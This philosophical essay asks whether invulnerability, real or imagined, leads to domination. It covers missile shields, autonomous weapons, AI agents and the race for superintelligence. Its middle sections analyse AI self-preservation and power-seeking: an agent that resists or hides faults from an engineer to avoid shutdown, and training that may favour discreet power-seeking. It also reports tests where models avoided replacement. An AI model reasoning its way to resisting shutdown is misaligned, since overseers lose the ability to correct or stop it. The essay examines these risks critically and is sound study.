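The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, saying that it needed protection from terrorists and from hostile states with a few missiles. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a shield meant to defend the country against Russia and China as well. He later named it Golden Dome and spoke of "forever ending the missile threat to the American homeland".

The most ambitious part of the plan would put interceptors in orbit, where they could hit missiles soon after launch. Scoles (2026), in *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*, reports that defence companies are competing to build this constellation, which doesn't exist yet. It would have to be vast because interceptors in low orbit keep moving around the Earth, so most are over the wrong place at any moment, and a missile's engines burn for only a few minutes. According to Wilkins (2026),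 in *There’s Not Enough Money in the World for Trump’s Golden Dome*, a panel of the American Physical Society estimated that stopping a single modern missile could take at least 1,600 interceptors.

The cost of Golden Dome is equally uncertain. The Pentagon puts it at $185 billion and the Congressional Budget Office at $1.2 trillion, according to Bureaucracy Times' *A Missile Shield for All Americans, Subject to Classification* (2026). Wilkins cites an estimate of $3.6 trillion over 20 years from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. In *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, the physicists Lamb and Grego (2026) reject the plan on both grounds.

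Supporters of missile defence have a reasonable case. Deterrence can't stop an accidental launch or a leader who doesn't care whether his country survives, but a shield might stop a few missiles in either case. Ronald Reagan asked in 1983 whether it wouldn't be better to save lives than to avenge them. Supporters also say that American restraint didn't achieve much. China greatly enlarged its nuclear arsenal when the United States had only 44 interceptors to defend its territory against long-range missiles, and Russia kept its own defences around Moscow. An enemy may also decide not to fire any missiles if he doesn't know which ones will get through.

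This last argument works best for a modest shield that nobody mistakes for complete safety. A shield that people trust too much could be worse than none. Suppose Arden's shield can stop only five missiles, but its president believes it can stop ten. He attacks Bray, and Bray's retaliation destroys five of his cities. Even a bad shield can start an arms race, because Bray has to plan for the possibility that it works.

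Of these cases, Trump's promise to end the threat forever comes closest to a fantasy of invulnerability. It aims to eradicate a danger and, given the physics, probably can't succeed. But a politician may exaggerate to win votes or money from Congress, and companies can seek the contracts without believing him. Trump's order of January 2025 also said that the United States would guarantee its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which would be unnecessary if planners expected the shield to stop everything.

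### Weapons that choose their own targets

Julia is already out of the conscript's reach, so a drone that needed no pilot would not make her any safer. Walsh and Schulzke therefore expect autonomous weapons, which once activated can select and attack targets without further human intervention, to affect public support about as much as existing drones do. They could still make force easier to use in other ways. There would be no pilot who might have qualms about killing a sleeping teenager, an enemy couldn't defeat the weapons by jamming the pilot's signal, and a government could launch thousands of them without training thousands of pilots.

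Some philosophers think autonomous weapons could be permissible. Simpson and Müller (2015) argue in *Just War and Robots' Killings* that this depends mainly on whether the weapons redistribute risk fairly, and that some will. An autonomous weapon that spared soldiers by putting more civilians in danger would presumably fail this test.

On 21 November 2026 a United Nations conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, but not necessarily binding ones. The 128 member states of the convention on conventional weapons could not agree to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Most wanted a binding treaty, but the convention works by consensus and Russia objected, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Before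 the conference, campaigners had counted 130 countries in favour of a binding treaty and about a dozen against, including Russia, Israel and the United States (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*).

Russia has lost enormous numbers of soldiers in Ukraine, so its position doesn't suggest that it believes itself invulnerable. It may want autonomous weapons because its soldiers die so easily. The ABM Treaty was easier to agree on than a ban on autonomous weapons would be, because each side could already destroy the other and both could save money. A ban would require countries that expect an advantage from these weapons to give it up. That advantage may not last, since more than 80 countries already had drones in 2020 and both armies in Ukraine use them to kill each other's soldiers.

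### Cost without denial

There is some evidence that protection makes force easier to use, though drones seem to have only a small effect on public opinion. But this doesn't confirm Butler's explanation. If a government loses fewer lives in an attack, the attack will be worth making for smaller gains, and a minister can see this while knowing that he and his country are vulnerable.

The Greek myth of Gyges illustrates the same point. Chamayou retells it in his book, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Theory of the drone 8*. Gyges, a shepherd, found a ring that made him invisible and used it to kill the king, marry the queen and take the throne. The ring worked, so he wasn't deluded about his safety, and he had every reason to remember how vulnerable he would be without it.

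Protection might also encourage violence by making people ignorant, which is closer to Gilson's account. Kaag and Kreps suggest that citizens who face no risk may stop understanding what war does to others. That may be true of voters, who rarely see the strikes, but drone crews are safer than bomber crews and see far more of the people they attack. Chamayou cites a military psychologist, Hugo Ortega, who found almost no post-traumatic stress among drone crews and said that boredom and shift work troubled them most. But Ortega also reported a sort of guilt in people who had watched a battle "in extraordinary detail".

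A protected government may be more willing to use force because it expects less harm in return, or because it denies that it can be hurt. To tell which, we would need to see what it does when its protection turns out to be worse than it thought. Suppose tests showed that Golden Dome would let half of an enemy's missiles through. A government that had only been weighing the likely harm would become as cautious as it was before it had the shield. If it suppressed the results, sacked the engineers and kept threatening its rivals, that would be much better evidence for Butler.

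## Would an AI that cannot be hurt seek to dominate?

Drones and missile shields protect people who still fall ill and need help, so governments are at most partly invulnerable. An artificial intelligence has no flesh to wound and might one day come closer to full invulnerability. If people who only imagine they can't be hurt are drawn to domination, a machine that really couldn't be hurt sounds even more dangerous.

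Whether it would be depends on what "invulnerable" means. Suppose a port uses an AI agent called Quay to direct its cranes and ships. An agent, in this sense, is a system that acts by itself to reach a goal, and Quay's goal is to move as many containers as possible. Laura, an engineer, can switch it off. Someone who called Quay invulnerable could mean any of four things:

- Quay feels nothing, so nothing that happens to it hurts.
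- Nobody can stop or destroy it.
- It depends on no one.
- It represents itself as invulnerable in one of these ways, rightly or wrongly.

### AI systems in 2026

Nobody has a reliable test for feeling in a machine, so it is uncertain whether today's AI systems feel anything. What they say about themselves doesn't settle the question. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies design chatbots to speak in the first person about their own states, mirror users' emotions and present what they do as care. A chatbot built this way could say "that hurts" whether or not it felt pain.

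People can stop AI systems. Laura can switch Quay off, and a company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers. A model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that training produces, is harder to get rid of because thousands of people may have copies. Such a model has a little actual invulnerability, like Anna in her reinforced car, although a copy does nothing until somebody runs it.

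Every AI system depends on people. Quay needs electricity, cooling and spare parts, and it relies on miners and chipmakers whom Laura has never met.

It is less clear whether any system represents itself as invulnerable. A language model can produce "nothing can harm me" after one prompt and the opposite after another. Carl's self-image counted as a fantasy because it guided what he did with his seat belt, so to attribute the same fantasy to an AI, we would need to find a self-image that consistently affects what the system does. *The Veto Variable* (2026), on how AI agents might respond to human control, leaves open whether the most advanced systems represent even being shut down as a disadvantage.

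### Nothing to deny

A Quay that repaired itself, generated its own power, withstood every weapon and felt nothing would be correct if it represented itself as beyond harm. It would have no vulnerability to disavow, no motive for disavowing one and no reminders to keep out of mind. Butler's sovereign subject injures other people partly to look invulnerable by contrast, which this Quay would not need to do. A truly invulnerable AI would therefore not inherit the pattern of disavowal that Butler and Gilson describe.

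This is easy to miss because storytellers usually leave their powerful beings a weakness. The Greek gods can't die, but they want honour and sacrifices. In Aristophanes' comedy *The Birds*, the birds build a city in the sky that stops the smoke of sacrifices from reaching the gods, who soon send envoys to negotiate. Gods like these do have something to disavow, which is their need for people.

The Quay that Laura can switch off also has something to deny, but it would need a motive to deny it. Klein, Benjamin and Nussbaum describe motives such as guilt, shame and the need for recognition, which all involve feeling. David's motive transfers more easily to a machine. He learned to sound certain because his company promoted people who did. Similarly, if developers train a system on ratings from users who like confident answers, they might produce one that sounds surer than it should.

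Sounding sure is still only a performance. Suppose Quay reports that its schedule cannot fail but keeps a spare crane in case it does. We would suspect disavowal in a person who did this, but training may simply have given Quay two separate habits, one for writing reports and one for allocating cranes. A critic could reply that disavowal in people is also just knowledge that guides some of their actions and not others. If so, an AI that people can stop might come to resemble Frank, the orchard owner who couldn't admit that he needed his pickers. But the reply gives us no reason to expect the same of an AI that nobody can stop.

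An AI could also dominate people without denying anything, as Ruth did when she kept her pickers' passports. It might do so because nobody could hit back, because control was useful to it, or because it had learned to imitate domineering people.

### When nobody can hit back

In his 1751 chapter *Of Justice*, the philosopher David Hume imagined rational creatures who lived among us but were too weak to resist us or make us suffer for mistreating them. He thought humanity would require us to treat them gently, but justice would not apply. If we wanted something they had, they would have to give it up at once, and our kindness would be their only protection.

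A sufficiently powerful AI could harm people without risking retaliation, so it would lack one reason for restraint that people normally have. But this would not give it a reason to attack, just as most adults have no wish to kick a pigeon even though they could do so without consequences.

Hume's real examples are more worrying than his imaginary one. He wrote that Europeans' superiority over the Indians of America "tempted us to imagine ourselves on the same footing", and so to abandon justice and even humanity. That footing was imagined, because the Indians could and did fight back. By Hume's account, then, the colonists' cruelty came partly from exaggerating their own power, which is close to what Butler says about the United States.

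He also thought that men were strong enough to keep women in slavery, but that women could usually break up the men's alliance with their charm. This was a rosy view of eighteenth-century marriage, but it suggests that strong people may hold back because they want something they can't get by force, such as affection. If an AI that cannot be hurt also wanted nothing of this kind, neither force nor charm would work on it.

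In another passage, Hume imagined people who could each survive and reproduce alone. He thought they would be incapable of justice and would always put themselves first. But he assumed that each of them loves only himself, so his argument doesn't show that an AI that depended on no one would be ruthless. Quay might have no concern for itself at all, in which case self-sufficiency wouldn't make it selfish.

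Self-sufficiency would remove one common motive for domination. Frank controlled his pickers because he needed their work, but an AI that needed nobody's work would have no use for servants. It might still want the land under our houses or the electricity in our cables, and taking them could be a disaster for us, though it would be more like evicting us than enslaving us.

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined that humans had shells like "giant land crabs" and could draw their food from the air. They could not injure or starve one another, so they would not need rules against violence and theft. Hart wanted to show how much of our law depends on our being able to hurt one another and having to eat.

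Hart's crabs can do without rules against violence because they are all equally safe. If only one had a shell, the others would need those rules more than ever, and the shelled crab would have less reason to obey them. More relevant to AI, then, is a chapter of Hart's 1961 book *The Concept of Law* (reposted as *Laws and Morals*), which lists "approximate equality" among the facts that make law necessary. People differ in strength and intelligence, but nobody is powerful enough to dominate everyone else for long without help. Even a dictator has to sleep and rely on guards who could turn against him, but a sufficiently advanced AI might not.

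Several powerful AIs might restrain one another, but this wouldn't necessarily help us. Hart points out that a legal system can protect slave owners without protecting slaves at all. If Quay and the AI at a rival port could wreck each other's cranes, both would have a reason to keep a truce, but the truce wouldn't have to protect the dockers.

Hart also remarks that angels, who are never tempted to harm anyone, would not need rules against it. An invulnerable AI with harmless goals would not need them either, but one with dangerous goals would be harder to stop than any human criminal. Invulnerability would not determine the AI's goals.

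Threats can still work on an AI that feels nothing. If Laura will switch Quay off for blocking the shipping lane, blocking it would mean moving fewer containers, so Quay has a reason to avoid doing so even without fear. But it also has a reason to stop Laura from reaching the switch.

### Self-protection without fear

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, gives the example of a chess robot. If its goal is to play good chess, it should try to avoid being turned off, because it can't play while it is off. He thinks similar reasoning applies to almost any simple goal, except odd ones such as turning oneself off, and gives a system reasons to acquire resources, copy itself and resist changes to its goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes a shorter version by the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't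 fetch coffee if you're dead".

The incentive to avoid being stopped can be strong. Suppose Quay earns 1 unit for every day it runs the port, and each day there is a 10% chance that somebody will stop it for good. It can expect to run for about 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 days and earn about 10 units. If it spends 20 units on protection that cuts the daily chance to 1%, it can expect to run for about 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100 days. After subtracting the 20 units, it would have about 80 units instead of 10.

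The calculation doesn't depend on fear, pride or a wish to live. But Quay gains from the protection only because somebody can stop it, and if nobody could, it would have no reason to spend anything on protection. Omohundro's argument therefore applies to agents that are vulnerable and plan accordingly, like Ruth, but not to agents that are invulnerable or deny that they are vulnerable. If he is right, an AI might be most inclined to seek control over people while they could still switch it off.

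The protection need not harm anyone, since the 20 units could pay for a backup generator. Quay would start to dominate people only if Laura were the main risk to it and controlling what she could do were the cheapest way to reduce that risk. Fisher argues in *Is your robot afraid of dying (and why you should care)?* that engineers could give AI sensible forms of self-preservation without endangering humans.

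The result also depends on several assumptions about Quay. Changing any one of them can make the protection a waste of units:

| What we assume | What the protection is worth | Should Quay pay 20 units? |
|---|---|---|
| The original example | About 90 units | Yes |
| The job ends after ten days | About 3 units | No |
| Each day's unit counts for a tenth less than the previous day's | About 4 units | No |
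| The goal is that the containers move, and an equally good system would take over | Nothing | No |
| Laura stops Quay only when a fault makes it lose units every day | Less than nothing | No |

With the other figures unchanged, the protection is worthwhile only if the job lasts longer than about five weeks. Designers could therefore reduce the incentive by giving agents short tasks. They could also give Quay a goal that doesn't depend on who does the work, although this would not help if the replacement had a different goal. A Quay built to move containers would still serve its goal less well by giving way to a system built to save fuel.

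The developers could also penalise Quay for interfering with Laura. A penalty of 100 units would outweigh the benefit of the protection if the developers always noticed the interference. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that they might not. Seeking power often produces results that developers reward, so if they punish only the power-seeking they can see, training may favour seeking power discreetly.

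The calculation also assumes that Quay can consider buying protection. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University, raises this objection to Omohundro's example. A chess program that searches only chess moves will never find "hide the power cable". This is a good reply about ordinary chess programs, but it is less reassuring about an agent that can write programs, send emails and order equipment.

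### Do most goals favour staying on?

Omohundro's argument starts from a known goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) considers what to expect of an agent whose goal is unknown.

Suppose Quay must settle permanently into one of three conditions: running the east dock, running the west dock, or being off. We don't know how its goal ranks them, but there are six possible rankings. Being off comes first in two, and running a dock comes first in the other four. If there were nine docks instead of two, being off would come first in only one ranking in ten. Staying on comes first in most rankings simply because there are more ways to be on than off.

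Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and give it a formula:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current state, and R(s) is the reward for already being in it. V* is the most reward the agent could collect from that state onwards. The discount rate γ is between 0 and 1, and is higher when the agent gives future rewards more weight. The average is over the goals the agent might have. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is, and the fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

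Suppose, for example, that each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in the off state gets 1/2 on average. An agent that can choose the better of two states and stay there gets 2/3 on average, so it has more power.

The paper proves that in many environments, avoiding permanent shutdown is the best strategy for most reward functions. One of its examples is the video game *Pac-Man*, in which ghosts chase the player around a maze. A caught player is stuck at "game over", while a living player can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Staying alive is therefore best for most goals, including those unrelated to the game's score. This answers critics who say that only someone who confuses machines with people would expect machines to avoid shutdown.

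But the theorem relies on strong assumptions. The agent always makes the best possible choice, and its world has a finite number of states, all of which it can observe. For the result about shutdown, the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so rewards from any limited period make no difference. "Most" means most ways of shuffling the same rewards among the states, with each counted equally.

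Turner and colleagues acknowledge that agents in the real world can't see everything and rarely behave optimally. They also point out that designers try to choose good reward functions rather than picking them at random. They conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

According to *The Veto Variable*, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár later extended the analysis to agents that learn their goals in training, and argued that such agents are likely to avoid shutdown in new situations. But the paper adds that Turner has since argued that trained systems don't try to maximise reward. Rewards make some behaviour more likely, as treats do with a dog, but the dog may end up liking its trainer or the park.

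Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that even if power would help an agent reach its goals, the agent might not pursue it, let alone pursue enough to disempower humanity. He says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He adds that "power" in the theorem he discusses means only being well placed to achieve one's goals, and that those goals could be something like saving the whales.

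Thorstad also objects to how the theorem counts states. Suppose we replace Quay's single off state with eight harmless ones, which he calls Dreamland. In each, Quay is cut off from the port forever, counting sheep in one, goats in another, and so on. Quay could now settle in ten states, and one of the harmless eight comes first in eight rankings out of ten. By the theorem's reasoning, most goals would now lead Quay to retire. If that reasoning is sound, we can solve the problem by teaching AI about Dreamland. If Quay would treat the eight states as hardly different from being off, then the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

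A defender of the theorem could reply that the docks differ in ways that matter to many goals, whereas counting sheep and counting goats do not. That is plausible for Quay, but it depends on what real goals are like. Turner and colleagues recognise this difficulty in a footnote, saying that some ways of arranging the rewards may be more likely than others.

Thorstad thinks modern language models are unlikely to have disastrous goals, because they understand morality too well to follow instructions blindly. He asked GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The answer was no, with sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence against the old idea of a machine that takes every order literally. But a chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak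 evidence of what an agent would do halfway through a month-long task, when a small breach of the rules would help it finish.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes a position between these two. It defends a "kernel of truth" in the idea that power helps with most goals, but says this may not tell us much about how future systems will behave. To predict that, we would need to know what training teaches them.

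### Learning from domineering people

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. Some of these people are like Frank. They write memoirs about building a company single-handedly, promise total victory in speeches and sneer in posts at anyone who needs help. The text also includes stories about machines, such as *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the computer HAL 9000 kills most of a spaceship's crew after learning that two of the astronauts mean to disconnect it.

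A model that has learned to continue such texts might act like Frank or HAL in a similar position. For example, it might belittle the people it relies on or hide a fault that would justify switching it off. It could do this without being vulnerable or denying anything, just as an unmarried actor can play a jealous husband. Of the three routes, only this one could lead an invulnerable AI to reproduce the behaviour that Butler and Gilson describe.

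Ben, the driver who hated to look nervous, got the ideal of invulnerability from films and from other men, and an AI might get it from the same films. This possibility is closest to Gilson's account, because she thinks people absorb the ideal from those around them.

Xu and colleagues mention a chatbot that declared its love for a journalist. The chatbot was Microsoft's Bing, and the journalist was Kevin Roose of the *New York Times*, who talked with it in February 2023. After Roose brought up the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a hidden "shadow self", it also wrote that it wanted to be free and powerful. The simplest explanation is that the program was continuing a familiar kind of scene. In researchers' later tests, models from several companies have acted to avoid being replaced.

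But the same training text also describes the Stoic Epictetus, many nurses, and people who admit their mistakes, look after their parents and retire when they promised to. So imitation alone doesn't make domination likely. Developers also train their models to behave like helpful assistants, but testing is needed to find out whether the models still behave this way in unusual situations.

An agent that resists shutdown may be following a script or protecting its goal, and the remedies differ. To find out which, Laura could vary the wording and the stakes separately. In some trials she would announce that she was going to kill Quay at midnight, and in others she would log a routine replacement. In half of each, the new system would move just as many containers as Quay, and in the other half it would move none. If Quay was imitating HAL, the dramatic wording should make it resist more. If Quay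 was protecting its goal, the wording should matter little, and Quay should stop resisting when the new system would do the job equally well.

The two explanations can also both be true. A system might first resist Laura because it is copying a story. If resisting her lets it move more containers, and the developers reward it for the number moved, training will strengthen the habit.

### Would it help to make AI vulnerable?

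Some researchers think the real danger is an AI with nothing to lose, and want to build machines that can be harmed. One source of this idea is a 2019 article by Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*. Homeostasis is the process by which a living body keeps itself within the limits it needs to survive, for example by sweating when it is hot. Man and Damasio proposed robots with soft, damageable bodies that would have to regulate themselves similarly. They hoped this might give machines something like feelings and a reason to care about what they did.

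In 2023 Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues, including Damasio, applied the idea to AI safety in *Preventing antisocial robots*. They argued that an AI that could read people's emotions without sharing them might behave like a sociopath, and that artificial vulnerability could help give it real empathy.

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) make the proposal more precise in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*. They call an agent vulnerable to the extent that changes to its sensors, moving parts or decision-making make it more likely to end up in a state in which it can never act again. They call it mortal if such states exist and nobody will reset it. An ordinary game-playing program isn't mortal, because it starts again after every defeat.

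Suppose a robot of this kind works in a care home, where it helps Nora, who is eighty-four, out of bed. Its battery runs down and its grip wears out. To keep going for years, it has to understand how its surroundings affect it and keep plenty of options open. Those options depend partly on people. If the caretaker falls ill, nobody will repair the robot's hand, so it has a reason to look after him. Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest that the robot may eventually treat people who coordinate with it reliably as part of itself, and so care for them as it cares for itself.

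This resembles Gilson's hope that people who accept their own vulnerability will respond better to other people's. But the simulations that Christov-Moore and colleagues cite give only limited support. In one, two agents each had to keep their own condition within safe limits to survive. An agent that could see its partner's condition helped only when that condition also counted in its own drive. In another, the researchers included a simulated pet's states in what an agent represented, and the agent gave up some of its own freedom of movement so that the pet could move more.

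In both cases, the agent took care of another only after its designers had made the other's condition one of its own concerns. Vulnerability alone did not produce care, just as being robbed did not make Henry, the shopkeeper, think about the frightened teenagers outside his shop. Vulnerability may not have been necessary either. Perhaps designers could make a robot that had nothing to lose give weight to Nora's safety, although it is an open question whether a being that cannot suffer can really care.

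The argument from mutual dependence has the weakness illustrated by Hume's creatures. The robot has a reason to look after the caretaker while it needs him, but that reason disappears if it learns to repair its own hand. Nora, who can't repair anything, never gave it such a reason. Christov-Moore and colleagues reply that cooperating with people usually opens up more possibilities in the long run than restricting them does. This is often true among rough equals, but it is less certain when one side is far more capable.

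Treating reliable people as part of oneself could also go badly wrong, because coercion can make people reliable. Frank's pickers were very reliable while he had their passports. A robot that cared about whatever it could predict and coordinate with might find it easiest to include people by making them predictable.

A more direct objection is that an agent with something to lose has more reason to resist being stopped. Christov-Moore and colleagues propose agents that seek "empowerment", meaning influence over a wide variety of future states. This is close to what Turner and colleagues call power, and an agent that can never act again has none. The proposal would therefore deliberately build in the incentive that worries the theorem's defenders. In the earlier calculation, Quay avoided shutdown only because it would move fewer containers if it were shut down, so its designers could remove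 the incentive by changing its task. An agent whose basic drive was to keep running would have the incentive whatever its task.

Christov-Moore and colleagues concede that a vulnerable agent "might resist shutdown or correction". They answer that an AI powerful enough to reshape the world, but with no stake in it, could be more dangerous. They also think that vulnerable agents may accept correction more readily because they share some of our priorities. But people share those priorities, and many still resist correction, often because they feel vulnerable.

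They also argue that a mortal agent would learn to be cautious about anything it could not undo. That would be valuable if it made the robot hesitate before giving Nora a dangerous drug. But the robot could not undo its own permanent shutdown either, so the same caution could lead it to resist the engineer who came to switch it off.

Designers might avoid part of this problem by making a robot vulnerable to damage but not to being switched off. The robot in Nora's care home could have a hand that tears if it pulls too hard, which would teach it to be gentle. Its goals could give it no reason to prefer being on to being off. It would lack the mortality that Christov-Moore and colleagues consider essential, and it would still need to learn that Nora's skin matters too, not only its own glove.

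## Is the attempt to build superintelligence a pursuit of invulnerability?

An AI may have no vulnerability to disavow, but the people who build it are mortal. Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some supporters hope it will end disease and even ageing, and others hope it will put their country permanently ahead of its rivals. Both hopes sound like wishes to be beyond harm. Critics have accused technologists of such wishes since at least the 1990s, though mostly without drawing on Butler or Gilson.

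### Leaving the body behind

The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles comes closest to Butler and Gilson. In *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), she criticised the roboticist Hans Moravec's dream of copying a person's mind into a computer, where it could outlive the body. In a sentence quoted in Goodreads' *How We Became Posthuman Quotes*, she hopes people can use information technology without "fantasies of unlimited power and disembodied immortality". She wants them to celebrate being finite and to remember that they depend on a complex material world to survive. According to *Pernicious Couplings and Living in the Splice*, Hayles also argued that the early study of computers and control systems need not have led anyone to separate minds from bodies.

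Suppose Oscar, who is seventy-five, pays a company to copy his mind onto a server. Even if the copy is Oscar, which many philosophers doubt, it needs electricity, cooling and someone to replace broken disks. Instead of his heart and his doctor, he now depends on a company that could go bankrupt. Hayles is right about him if he thinks he has escaped from the material world, but not if he keeps three backups and worries about the power supply because he knows he hasn't.

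Hayles could not have drawn on Butler's essays on vulnerability, which came later. Her sentence contains much of what Butler called a fantasy of mastery, including the denial of dependence, but she doesn't say in it that people who have the fantasy go on to dominate others.

More recent critics are harsher. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, writes that ideas about superintelligence serve "infantile fantasies of omnipotence and immortality". This resembles Nussbaum's account of shame as rooted in an infant's wish to be all-powerful, but Grba doesn't explain how infancy affects engineers. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, compares the promise of escaping our bodies to the Book of Revelation, with the AI researcher as the saviour. Thelot asks who would be saved, and suspects it would be an elite of "techno-ascetics" who could afford the technology.

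### Eugenics, the Cold War and profit

Other critics make a similar charge for different reasons. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that a group of overlapping ideologies explains why so many people want artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match humans at most intellectual tasks. Gebru's institute, DAIR, introduces these ideologies in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. They include transhumanism, which aims to improve human bodies and minds through technology, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to people in the distant future. Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI come from the Anglo-American eugenics movement. According to the abstract reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, many of the eugenicists' prejudices remain, including ableism, the prejudice against disabled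 people.

Ableism connects Gebru and Torres's argument with Gilson's, because someone who ranks people by intelligence may also regard needing help as a defect. But an idea's origins don't show why people hold it today. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed much of modern statistics, were eugenicists, yet a psychologist can calculate a correlation without sharing their views. Gebru and Torres would need to show that the old prejudices still affect what AI companies build.

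They also argue, without relying on history, that nobody can properly test whether an AGI is safe, because nobody has defined what it is supposed to do. An engineer, by contrast, can test a bridge because she knows what loads it has to carry. A developer could reply that testers can still look for particular dangers, such as whether a system helps people make weapons, but passing those tests wouldn't show that the system was safe in general.

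In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (*Noema* magazine, December 2025), O'Sullivan traces the idea of superintelligence to the Cold War, when strategists at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, planned for nuclear war and treated intelligence as pure calculation. Later writers imagined a machine that would improve itself until it far surpassed humans. O'Sullivan thinks technology executives now use this story to gain money and power, because warning that AI could destroy humanity makes them look like humanity's indispensable guardians.

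He says the story also distracts from the people AI already harms, such as the workers who look at pictures of child abuse all day so that AI systems can learn to filter them out. In a lecture announced in the Royal Institute of Philosophy's *If you're not outraged about AI, you're not paying attention*, the philosopher Alice Crary similarly argues that talk of approaching AGI hides the injustice and environmental damage AI companies are responsible for, and that longtermists have helped to hide it.

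Gilson would recognise this as ignorance that serves somebody's interests. But neither O'Sullivan nor Crary bases the charge on a theory of vulnerability, and O'Sullivan's explanation competes with Gilson's. He says the contest between AI companies is really about profit, and people can pursue profit without denying that they will die.

Part of his argument is also already dated. He called superintelligence theoretical and compared AGI to a deadline that had kept slipping for decades. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that by September 2026, Anthropic's AI system Claude had written over 90% of the company's code and was speeding up work on its successor. Preparing for more powerful AI is now a practical matter, though this doesn't help the people filtering the pictures.

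### Deterrence between AI powers

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let whoever has it dominate the world. He was analysing a possibility, but some people have since treated it as a goal. Hendrycks and colleagues report that a US government commission suggested developing superintelligence through a new version of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

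They think this would be a disaster. China could watch the site by satellite and would have two reasons to attack it. If the Americans lost control of their AI, it might kill everyone, and if they kept control, they could dictate terms to China.

Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect a standoff, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Suppose Arden, the country that built a missile shield, now tries to build superintelligence before its rival Bray. Bray first sends spies. Then it bribes an engineer to spoil the training data, or hacks the cooling system so that the chips overheat. If that fails, it might bomb the data centre. Arden could bury its computers, but building underground might take three to five times as long, and Bray could sabotage the site in the meantime. If Arden expects this, it may decide not to try to build superintelligence.

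Like the treaty that limited missile shields, this plan requires powerful states to remain vulnerable to each other. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend agreements not to fortify data centres. In one way the plan is closer to Butler's hopes than nuclear deterrence was, because the main target would be machines in remote places, not cities full of people. But a government that could not stop a rival's project might threaten other targets too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if companies learned to protect their projects against hackers and other saboteurs, only the threat of missiles would be left, which would be dangerously unstable.

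The plan is also a limited example of accepting vulnerability. The powers would be vulnerable to each other but would cooperate to keep advanced chips from terrorists and "small pariah states". There are good reasons not to help terrorists make biological weapons. But a small country would have no way to stop a superpower's project, even though it would suffer just as much if the superpower lost control of it.

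RAND, where O'Sullivan begins his story, has recently published arguments against racing. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that a race is dangerous because it rests on the expectation that whoever gets AGI first will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. It proposes making the American AI industry more resilient instead. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* similarly proposes resilience and mutual restraint rather than threats of preventive war. If Bray could recover from a cyberattack by a more advanced Arden, it would have less reason to bomb Arden's data centres first. Such resilience is closer to the security without invulnerability that Gilson looks for.

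### The wish for a lasting lead

People may be disavowing their vulnerability if they don't acknowledge their dependence, shift their exposure to harm onto others, refuse limits, or punish admissions of weakness. The wish for a lasting lead over rivals fits some of these signs better than others.

Supporters of building superintelligence acknowledge some kinds of dependence and neglect others. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the United States relies on chips from Taiwan, and they want it to make more of its own. They also point out that many of the researchers in an American Manhattan Project would have to be Chinese nationals, even though the project would be meant to defeat China. The people who filter disturbing pictures get less attention. O'Sullivan says that there are hundreds of thousands of them, mostly in poorer countries, and that discussions of AI ethics rarely mention their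 suffering. But companies in many industries say little about their worst-paid workers, and a wish to avoid bad publicity would explain that.

There is better evidence that AI companies shift exposure to harm onto others. O'Sullivan describes how Elon Musk's AI company pollutes the air in Boxtown, a working-class and largely Black part of Memphis. He adds that investors will keep the profits if AI succeeds, while the public will bear much of the cost if it fails.

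The risk of losing control of AI is different, since it threatens the developers too. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that governments in a race might accept a risk of more than 10% that AI escapes human control, if the alternative were falling behind. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. A 10% risk is more than 30,000 times as high. A leader who took it would be risking the lives of people who had never agreed to it. But he might know that he could die too, and think that defeat would be worse.

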